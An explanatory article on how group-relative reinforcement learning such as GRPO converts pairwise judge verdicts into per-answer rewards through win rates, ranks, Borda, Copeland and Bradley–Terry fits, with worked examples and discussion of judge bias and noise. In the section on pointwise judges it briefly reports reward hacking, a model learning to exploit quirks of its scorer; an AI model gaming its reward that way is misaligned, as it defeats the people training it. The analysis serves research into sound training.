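# Round-robin, knockout and Borda-style rewards from pairwise judges in group-relative reinforcement learning

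## What is group-relative reinforcement learning, and why use a judge that compares answers?

In group-relative reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that are better than the rest of the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) call methods of this kind the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

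Every group-relative method needs a reward, which is one number per answer. A short program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem with a known solution. For tasks that no program can score, such as writing a travel plan or a short story, developers often use a second model as a judge. If the judge compares answers two at a time, it produces wins and losses. Rules from sport and voting theory, such as round robin, knockout and Borda, turn these results into rewards.

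### One training step

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, written π, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The best-known group-relative method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group. One step runs as follows:

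1. The policy generates K answers to one prompt. These form the group. *DeepSeekMath* used K = 64; groups of 8 or 16 are common in later work with judges.
2. Each answer i receives a reward r_i.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage, a signed number that measures how the answer did against its group: A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that every token of answer i becomes more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of A_i.

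GRPO also limits how much one step can change the model. It ignores any further gain once an answer's tokens have become much more or much less probable than they were at sampling time, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

Suppose K = 8, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If seven answers are correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

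Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. It multiplies the differences from the mean by about three in the seven-to-one group and by two in the evenly split group, so prompts whose answers nearly all receive the same reward get more weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard this as a bias and remove it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses A_i = r_i − mean. It also drops a division by answer length that had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied to language models in *Back to Basics*, compares each reward with the mean of the other K − 1: A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1).

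It is less clear how much the choice to divide by the standard deviation matters in practice. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so keeping or dropping the division decides which prompts drive learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a drawback of dropping it, which is that hard questions with only a few correct answers get less weight, though they may be valuable to learn from. In a small test with a one-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO by 0.003 and 0.018 in accuracy on two runs, a gap about as large as the difference between the runs. The division does more harm when a noisy judge replaces the answer key.

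### Why subtracting the mean is safe

A baseline is a quantity that a method subtracts from each reward to reduce noise. Suppose every answer to a prompt earns between 0.8 and 0.9. Without a baseline, each training step strongly raises the probability of the sampled answers, whatever their relative quality, and lowers the probability of the rest. These effects cancel over many steps, but in any single step the randomness of sampling outweighs the small differences in quality. Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 leaves only those differences.

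A baseline also leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that it does not depend on the answer it is subtracted from. The reason is short. Training moves the policy along the gradient of log π(y), the direction that makes answer y more probable, multiplied by the reward. A constant b in place of the reward contributes, on average over the answers the policy would sample,

b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇(1) = 0.

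The probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the weights are, so the sum has no gradient.

RLOO meets the condition directly because its baseline leaves out the answer's own reward. GRPO's group mean includes that reward, but Liu and colleagues show that r_i − mean is exactly (K − 1)/K times the RLOO advantage. This constant factor only changes the step size, so both methods update the model in the same direction as long as GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

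All of this assumes that an answer does not affect the rewards of the other answers in its group. The assumption holds when rewards come from an answer key or from a judge that grades each answer separately. Gao and colleagues show that it fails when rewards are computed from the whole group, as win rates are.

### When there is no answer key

Automatic checkers can verify the final number in a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests, but they are limited to domains with accessible answers or specifications, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Elsewhere a model has to do the evaluating, and their survey distinguishes two forms. A pointwise judge scores a single answer to a prompt, while a pairwise judge chooses between two answers to the same prompt. The survey recommends the pairwise form where relative differences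 matter more than absolute scores.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. This removes anything the judge's scores correctly reflect about the prompt as a whole, such as that it is easy and all the answers are good. Only the differences between answers in the group remain in the advantages, and pointwise judges are weak at measuring those differences.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *ArenaRL* while training agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They took groups of answers that the policy had generated for an example query during training and had a judge grade each answer alone, many times. As the policy improved, its answers grew more alike and their scores bunched into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. Repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers, so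 a good part of the apparent ranking was noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation then hides how small the differences were. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four answers with scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 get the same advantages. The 0.02 gap in the second group might reverse if the judge graded again, yet it moves the policy as strongly as the 0.6 gap in the first. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same effect in image generation, calls it "illusory advantage" and says it causes reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit quirks of the scorer. Dr. GRPO would avoid the magnification, because its advantages in the second group are only −0.01 and +0.01, but it would not make the judge better at telling the answers apart.

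The *ArenaRL* measurement covers an example query, so it does not show how common the problem is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a broader test on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and it gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but at 0.27 within a prompt. Much of the judge's apparent skill lay in recognising which prompts had drawn good answers in general, and group-relative training discards that information.

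Landesberg then had the same judge compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The gain from picking the judge's favourite over picking at random rose from 21.1% to 61.2% of what a perfect chooser would achieve. In 3,662 pairs, the scores had tied although the reference ratings differed. When the judge compared these answers directly, it reached a decision on nearly all of the pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. So the judge could often detect a difference that its scores did not show. However, the candidates came mostly from different models or system prompts, and 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one. Direct comparison also did not always do better at picking the best of four answers on a fixed budget. The study tested only selection and did not train any models.

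*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion with two other judges, and also shows that a more capable judge does not necessarily give more useful scores. The stronger judge was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring, because it clustered its scores at the ends of the scale, giving 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9. Half of the pairs tied when it scored them, against 2.7% when it ranked them.

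Pointwise grading can still work. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise judge of images to separate candidates of similar quality, using about 4,000 preference pairs that included hard ones with small gaps, and then used it successfully as a reward. The method uses comparisons to train the judge, and afterwards each answer needs only one grading. The case for comparing answers during reinforcement learning is strongest where the judge is an off-the-shelf model and the answers in a group are close in quality.

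### The table of verdicts

When a pairwise judge compares answers i and j, its verdict w_ij is 1 if i wins, 0 if j wins and 1/2 if they tie. Comparing every pair in a group of K answers fills a K × K table, except for the diagonal. Each comparison gives two entries, since w_ij + w_ji = 1, so the full table takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16.

Position bias has to be dealt with before such a table is used, because a pairwise judge's verdict depends partly on which answer it sees first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won the majority of repeated judgments on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini it won on 17, which is within the range of chance. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed pairs of text summaries to three judges in both orders. The order affected the outcome in 908 cases for Claude-Haiku-4.5,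 which chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much milder lean. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position, the opposite of its lean in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, so a fixed correction for each model would be unsafe.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is most pronounced when two answers are close in quality, as answers sampled from one policy often are. Grading each answer alone can also be subject to order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging a grading rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

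The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to accept a verdict if both orders agree and record a tie if they do not. This amounts to averaging the two results. If an unbiased judge would prefer answer i with probability p, and being shown first adds b to that probability while being shown second subtracts b, the average is ((p + b) + (p − b))/2 = p. *ArenaRL* uses a variant in which the judge scores both answers in each order and the higher total wins, so a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. Both methods double the number of judge calls, to 56 for a group of 8. Swapping does not remove biases related to the answers themselves, such as a preference for longer ones.

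After swapping, the table for a group of four answers might look like this, with each row showing one answer's results against the others:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | – | 1/2 | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| **d** | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Answer a has the most wins, but it lost to d, which lost to both of the others. The GRPO formula takes only one reward for each answer, so it can't use these pairwise results directly. The table doesn't determine what the four rewards should be.

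## How do pairwise verdicts become a reward for each answer?

The simplest rule is to count wins. An answer's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

r_i = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ w_ij, where the sum runs over the K − 1 other answers j.

In the table above, answer a won two of its three comparisons, so its reward is 2/3. Answers b and c each have a win and a tie, so each gets 1/2, and d gets 1/3 for its single win. *Pref-GRPO* uses win rates as rewards, as the SPO algorithm had done in 2024. In the round-robin version of ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues use win rates only to rank the answers, then compute each answer's reward from its rank.

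How ties are scored can change the order of the answers. The formulas in *Pref-GRPO* and *ArenaRL* count only outright wins, so a tie adds nothing to either answer's score. In the table, that would lower b and c to 1/3, the same as d, although the judge preferred both to d. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The sum is wins minus losses, which carries the same information as a win rate that counts a tie as half a win.

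In a full round robin, the win rates of the K answers always add up to K/2. Each of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons is worth one point, which goes to the winner or is split between the two answers, and an answer's win rate is its points divided by its K − 1 comparisons. The mean reward is therefore always 1/2, and an answer gets a positive advantage exactly when its win rate is above 1/2.

The average reward is constant, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the average is constant but gives its value as zero, although the paper's formula gives 1/2. To track progress, the study used a judge to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

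### A clear order, worked in full

Suppose the judge puts four answers in a clear order, so that each one beats every answer below it.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Win rate | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Win rate minus the mean | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The standard deviation is the square root of (0.25 + 0.028 + 0.028 + 0.25)/4, or 0.373, and dividing the third row by it gives the fourth. (The other common definition of the standard deviation divides by K − 1 = 3 instead of 4, and would make the outer advantages ±1.16.)

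When pairwise verdicts put K answers in a clear order, the top answer's advantage is √(3(K − 1)/(K + 1)). This is 1.53 for a group of 8 and 1.63 for a group of 16, and it stays below √3, about 1.73, for any group size. The worst of eight answers gets −1.53, even if it is far worse than the other seven. If an answer key instead marks one of the eight wrong and the rest right, the wrong answer gets −2.65.

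### Ranks and rescaling

Some methods keep only the final order of the answers. Zhang and colleagues number them from 0 for the best to K − 1 for the worst and set

r_i = 1 − rank_i/(K − 1).

When the answers have a clear order, the rank-based reward equals the win rate, because the answer with rank k beats exactly K − 1 − k others. Ranks are useful because any tournament format can produce them, including a bracket in which most pairs never meet.

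Win rates and ranks give different rewards when the verdicts do not form a strict ranking. In the earlier table, where a lost to d, the win rates run only from 1/3 to 2/3. Ranks would spread the rewards from 0 to 1 and would need a tie-break between b and c, which the judge considered equal. The advantage of ranks is that every group without tied ranks receives the same set of rewards, and so has the same standard deviation. Dividing by it then no longer gives some prompts more weight than others.

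Min–max scaling also stretches the rewards, but it keeps their relative spacing:

r_i = (score_i − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score).

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a method for long-form writing, applies min–max scaling to the points that answers collect over several rounds. In the earlier table, this scaling turns 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3 into 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. It has no effect under standard GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or stretch of the whole set. For the same reason, win counts, win rates and wins minus losses all give the same advantages under standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so min–max scaling would triple the advantages in this group.

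### Borda and Copeland scores

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in which each voter ranks m options and gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. An option gets one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, so its total is the number of pairwise contests it wins across all voters.

The same idea works with probabilities. If p_ij is the probability that i beats j, then, as *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) defines it,

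Borda_i = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ p_ij,

which is the chance that i beats an opponent picked at random from the others. The probability can come from a population of voters, from repeated calls to one judge or from the judge's own confidence. (Research on "dueling bandits" studies how to find the best option through noisy pairwise contests.)

The Copeland score ignores the size of each victory. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) defines it as the number of opponents j for which p_ij is above 1/2, then divides by K − 1 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) adds half a point for each tie. The option with the highest score can still lose to another option, as a did to d in the earlier table.

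If the judge gives one decisive verdict per pair, each p_ij is either 1 or 0, and the Borda and Copeland rules both count wins. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) shows more generally that a Copeland score computed from single outcomes is a linear transformation of the Borda score. The two rules also agree when the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, because the only possible results are a win, a tie and a loss. They can differ only when the judge gives at least three verdicts per pair or outputs probabilities.

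*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters choosing among three colours that also applies to a judge. Suppose the judge compares each pair of answers x, y and z five times. Answer x beats z in all five comparisons, and y beats both x and z by 3 to 2.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
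| Copeland score, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage from Borda | +0.93 | +0.46 | −1.39 |
| Advantage from Copeland | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 |

Borda scores x highest because it beats z by a wide margin and loses only narrowly to y. Copeland scores y highest because it beats both other answers, and gives x no reinforcement.

Whether Borda or Copeland is right depends on why the verdicts vary. If they come from five people with settled tastes, a majority prefers y to each rival, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that training should respect that majority. If they come from five calls to one erratic judge, a score of 3 to 2 means little, since five coin flips would give y at least three wins half the time. Borda is safer for a noisy judge, because reversing one verdict between x and y changes their Borda scores by 0.1 each but swaps their Copeland scores.

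The name a paper gives its reward does not reliably indicate how the reward is calculated. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call the reward in SERL, a method in which a model judges its own answers, "Copeland-style". By the definitions above it is a Borda score, because they collect four verdicts per pair, half of them with the order swapped, and count each verdict separately.

### Fitted strengths

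Another approach treats the verdicts as evidence about a hidden quality. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a strength s_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, and these become the rewards. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same model on another scale. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) converts a strength s_i to an Elo rating E_i with E_i = 1500 + (400/ln 10) × s_i, so one unit of strength is about 174 Elo points. A lead of 400 points corresponds to a 91% chance of winning.

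Elo systems usually update ratings one comparison at a time. Each rating moves by k × (actual result − expected result), so an upset changes it more than a predictable win. Liu and colleagues used Elo rewards as a baseline, with k = 32 and min–max scaling to between −1 and 1. A single pass through the verdicts gives ratings that depend on the order of the verdicts, which a Bradley–Terry fit avoids.

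Fitting strengths looks quite different from counting wins, yet it produces the same order if the data cover all pairs equally. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which means that the wins the model predicts for an answer equal the wins it actually has:

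Σ σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ p_ij, summing over the other answers j.

Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if i had also tied with itself, turns the left side into f(s_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − s_j) over all K answers. This function is the same for every answer and increases with t, so one answer has a higher strength than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo had the underlying equation before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

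The result holds even when the verdicts do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the example with x, y and z, the fit ranks x above y and implies that x would win 58% of their contests, although y won 60%. Halpern and colleagues add that replacing each p_ij with the majority verdict before fitting produces the Copeland order instead.

The theorem assumes that a best fit exists, but a clear order has none. Answer a never loses, so raising its strength always makes the verdicts more likely. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a penalty of (λ/2) × Σ s_i² to the quantity that the fit minimises. With λ = 0.1, the four answers in the clear order get strengths of about 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29. Their advantages are ±1.35 and ±0.42, compared with ±1.34 and ±0.45 for win rates. For a full round robin with one verdict per pair, the fit therefore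 gives almost the same advantages as win rates. It is more useful when some comparisons are missing.

Training experiments have not found a clear winner among these rules either. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B five times with each of several rules and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The untrained model scored 49.1%. Training with win rates raised this to 51.6%, with Elo ratings to 52.0%, and with a Plackett–Luce fit, which for pairwise verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, to 51.5%. The standard deviations between runs were 1.0 to 1.5 points, so these three rules are indistinguishable. RankCentrality, which scores answers by how often a random walk from losers to winners visits them, scored lowest of the rules, at 49.9%.

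HodgeRank reached 52.5%. It uses least squares to fit scores whose differences match the verdicts as closely as possible. When every pair is compared and weighted equally, these scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from them as from win rates. Unless the two implementations treated ties differently, the 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and win rates is chance, and other differences of that size in this experiment could be too.

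### What happens to the size of a difference?

A win counts as 1 regardless of the margin, so the advantages in the clear order above are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether a is excellent and d is useless or all four answers are almost equally good.

*Pref-GRPO* presents this as a benefit, arguing that the size of score differences is mostly uninformative when a pointwise judge grades similar images. That is reasonable, but although win rates make the order more trustworthy, they don't shrink the large updates that small differences cause.

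In the extreme case, four answers are equally good and the judge, forced to choose, picks each winner at random. Of the 64 possible sets of verdicts, 24 form a perfect order, so 37.5% of such groups receive exactly the advantages above. The others also produce a training signal, because six wins cannot be shared equally among four answers. Random verdicts only add noise, which cancels out over many steps. A slight but consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, doesn't cancel out, and if the answers are otherwise equal, it determines the whole update.

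The simplest remedy is to allow ties, so that a judge that rates all the answers equal can give the whole group zero advantages. How often the judge declares a tie depends on its instructions. Under the main prompt in *Voting with the Graph*, the judge must name a winner even when one response is only slightly but clearly better, and should declare a tie only when the responses are truly equivalent.

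Soft verdicts are a finer tool. In place of 1 or 0, w_ij becomes the probability that the judge assigns to i, or the share of repeated calls that i wins. Suppose that in a group of four the better answer of any pair wins with probability 0.95, and that in another group the figure is 0.55:

| Better answer wins with probability | Win rates | Advantages without division | Advantages after division |
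|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95, 0.65, 0.35, 0.05 | ±0.45, ±0.15 | ±1.34, ±0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.55, 0.52, 0.48, 0.45 | ±0.05, ±0.02 | ±1.34, ±0.45 |

The win rates now reflect how confident the judge is, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference again. The same happens with ties. If a beats d and every other pair ties, the win rates are 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, and GRPO turns them into the same advantages as 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. To keep the size of a difference, a method needs graded verdicts and must drop the division, as Dr. GRPO does. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses GRPO to train a judge and subtracts the mean without dividing, so as not to amplify small differences in calibration.

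There is little direct evidence on how much soft verdicts help. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a pilot in which a teacher model judged where each answer came from, without comparing groupmates. Rewarding the logarithm of the teacher's probability improved accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points across a mathematics dataset and a coding dataset, compared with 9.0 points for the plain probability and 7.3 for the yes-or-no verdict. But on the coding dataset alone, the yes-or-no verdict improved accuracy by 3.0 points and the plain probability by only 0.3. The pilot used one run per reward and about 300 test items per dataset. Outside training, *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses Elo ratings to select which version of an agent to develop further. It multiplies each rating update by the judge's confidence, so less confident verdicts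 change the ratings less.

A judge can also state the margin in words. Wu and colleagues have a model compare its own attempts at a programming task and label each preference as slight, clear or strong, and these labels count as weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the Bradley–Terry fit. They then standardise the fitted strengths and set those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero, so that answers close to the average are not separated. They rescale the rest so that the largest reward is 0.15 in size. Four failed attempts ranked in a consistent order with equal labels get rewards of +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. The limit ensures that an attempt that fails its tests never earns more than one that passes. Standardising removes the overall size of the differences, so these four attempts get the same rewards whether every preference is slight or every preference is strong.

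## How much does a reward depend on the other answers in the group?

Round-robin, knockout and Borda-style rewards all measure an answer against the others that the policy happened to sample with it. GRPO also compares pointwise scores within a group, but there the group affects only the baseline. Suppose a pointwise judge gives an answer a reward of 0.6, whether it appears in a weak group with a mean of 0.4 or a strong group with a mean of 0.7. Before any division by the standard deviation, its advantage is +0.2 in the weak group and −0.1 in the strong one.

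With win rates, the baseline stays at 1/2 because the group's K win rates always add up to K/2. An answer's reward changes with the group instead, so the same answer might win every comparison in the weak group and none in the strong one.

An answer also affects its groupmates' rewards, because a stronger answer takes more wins from them. Gao and colleagues define an answer's externality as the total expected reward of its groupmates. This is constant for pointwise scores. For win rates in a full round robin, it is K/2 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability that answer y beats another answer sampled from the policy.

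### The luck of the draw

The probability p(y) does not depend on which other answers are in the group, and a win rate estimates it from K − 1 comparisons. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the policy samples the groupmates independently, and the judge's errors are also independent, then y wins each comparison independently with probability p(y). The win rate then has mean p(y) and variance p(y)(1 − p(y))/(K − 1).

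Take a median answer, one that beats half of what the policy produces, in a group of four:

| Reward | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| GRPO advantage, if the group has a clear order | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

This answer should get an advantage of zero, but it never does. In one group out of eight it gets the full reward for first place, and in another it gets the full penalty for last place.

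Larger groups reduce the luck slowly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the win rate and p(y), is 0.5/√(K − 1) for a median answer. How much this matters depends on how large the real differences are. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) measured how often a pairwise judge picked the better of two answers that were close in quality. The figure was 55.1% for pairs one step apart on its quality scale and 63.5% for pairs two steps apart. If an answer beats each groupmate with one of these probabilities, its chance of a positive advantage is as follows:

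| Group size | Standard error for a median answer | Positive advantage if it wins 55.1% | Positive advantage if it wins 63.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 58% | 70% |
| 8 | 0.19 | 61% | 77% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 66% | 86% |

In a group of eight, training lowers the probability of a slightly better answer about 39% of the time. These random errors average out over many steps, but training needs more data as a result. Going from 8 to 16 answers more than quadruples the number of comparisons but cuts the standard error by only a third.

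Chance affects the reward much more in some methods. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs, so each answer meets only one opponent. The standard error for a median answer is 0.5, however large the group is.

The variance has two sources. Let q be the probability that y beats one particular opponent. Then p(1 − p) equals the variance of q across opponents plus the average of q(1 − q). The first part comes from which opponents are drawn, and the second from the judge's inconsistency. Asking the judge again about the same pair reduces only the second part. If the judge is perfectly consistent, q is always 0 or 1, and only comparing y with more opponents reduces the variance.

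An inconsistent judge can change rewards a lot when answers are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated verdicts often flipped on questions where the same judge's pointwise scores hardly differed. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, isolated the judge's effect by computing rewards four times for the same eight answers to each of 500 prompts. The average variance was 0.026 for pointwise scores and 0.016 for rewards based on ranking the correct answers. Part of that reduction may occur because the ranking reward is always zero when fewer than two answers are correct. Because the groups stayed fixed, the test also doesn't measure how rewards vary with which answers are sampled.

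Pointwise advantages also depend on luck, because the group's mean varies. In the best case, a perfect judge would grade each answer with its p(y). If all possible answers have a strict order, these grades are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a variance of 1/12, and the mean of K − 1 groupmates has a variance of 1/(12(K − 1)). That is a third of the variance of a median answer's win rate, which is noisier because a win or a loss discards the margin. Real pointwise judges are far from this ideal when answers are similar, so pairwise comparison can be worth the extra noise.

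### The training curve stays flat

The mean win rate never changes, so plotting it can't show whether the policy is improving, stalling or getting worse. Rewards from repeated brackets have much the same weakness. *Tournament-GRPO* explains that its reward curve can't reliably indicate convergence, because the set of comparisons changes with sampling, grouping and every policy update. The researchers used the training reward only to check that the reward computation was working normally.

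On Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, a policy trained on round-robin win rates scored 32.1 before training, 46.3 after one epoch and 50.6 after two. The mean win rate could not have shown this improvement. Declines are just as hard to see. A version that ran a two-way bracket three times per group fell from 52.3 after the first epoch to 47.8 after the second.

Methods that use the mean reward as an input also stop working, because the mean win rate never changes. *PAC* (2026), which trains one model on several tasks, fits a straight line to each task's recent mean reward and favours the tasks that are improving fastest. If the rewards were win rates, every slope would be zero and *PAC* could not tell which tasks were improving.

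*GOPO* (2026) avoids the problem by training on ranks but plotting the pointwise scores behind them, on both training and validation prompts. This requires a pointwise scorer. A separate held-out test is a more general solution, and other rewards need one too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a reward can climb while the model gets worse, and reports that even reward curves that did track the model's real ability lagged it by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

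### Bad groups still have winners

The best of four clearly ordered answers gets an advantage of +1.34 even if all four are useless. Pointwise scores don't fully prevent this, because GRPO reinforces any answer that beats the group average, as *GRRM* (2026) notes in a study of machine translation. When answers are graded against an answer key, a group of all wrong answers has no effect on training, but a pairwise judge will still pick a winner from that group unless it declares ties.

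Rewarding the best answer in a bad group can help if that answer is closer to success than the others. Wu and colleagues tested this with the small comparison rewards they add to test results. Training on test results alone gave a 14-billion-parameter model 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Comparing only the failed attempts raised this to 33.2%, while comparing only the successful ones gave 32.0%. Random bonuses in the same range gave 30.9%, so the order of the failures carried information. However, the judge saw a reference solution, which probably made progress easier to recognise than it would be in open-ended writing.

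There is also evidence that comparisons between poor answers teach less. *AIR* (2025) studied Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With score gaps controlled, training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave overall benchmark results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. This result concerns fixed datasets. It is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding because *AIR* compared good pairs with bad ones, while Wu and colleagues compared using the failures with ignoring them.

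### Rewards from different groups are not comparable

If an answer beats 80% of the policy's answers early in training and 30% of them later, its expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.3 even though the answer is the same. This is harmless within a single step, because each advantage depends only on rewards in the same group. It matters when a method stores rewards for later use or pools answers from many prompts.

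*Poolwise* (2026) examines pooled selection, in which a reward model scores responses to many prompts and keeps the best 30% overall. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change any choice between that prompt's responses, but it can change which responses survive the pooled selection. Win rates remove any such constant, so a cut-off of 0.7 would keep about as many answers from a prompt with eight poor answers as from one with eight good ones.

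### Adding an absolute reward

The simplest fix is to add a term that doesn't depend on the group. *Tournament-GRPO* gives each answer 1 extra point for following the required format. The mean reward can then rise, but mostly because the policy is learning the format.

The size of the term also matters. The tournament reward runs from 0 to 1, so a badly formatted answer that finishes first gets the same total as a well-formatted answer that finishes last. *RankBuffer* (2026) has a similar overlap in one of its baselines, which ranks answers after comparing every pair. An empty answer loses automatically and gets −1, but the lowest-ranked non-empty answer also gets −1, so only the format reward separates them.

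An added term also doesn't help when every answer in the group fails the check. The term is then the same for all of them and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, so the best of the failed answers gets the same advantage as it would without the term.

Keeping the comparison reward small doesn't solve this either if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Four failed attempts with rewards of +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15 get advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In a group where two answers pass and two fail, the answer key gives each passing answer an advantage of only about +1. The best of the four failures would move the policy more than a passing answer in the mixed group. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* (2026) subtracts the mean but multiplies by a fixed factor of 6 rather than dividing by the standard deviation, so smaller reward differences still produce smaller advantages.

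*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the absolute term contributes by comparing two rewards. The hybrid reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for rank. The pure reward uses rank alone. Both rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so the pure reward mainly loses information about how many answers were correct.

| Average score | Mathematics, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B model | Mathematics, 8B model | Logic, 8B model |
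|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with correctness only | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Pure rank reward | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| Hybrid reward | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The hybrid did better in three of the four columns and about equally well in the fourth. The absolute term may not explain the whole gap, because the two rewards also space the ranks differently. Niu and colleagues found that making the rank bonus too large lowers performance, because it dilutes the correctness signal.

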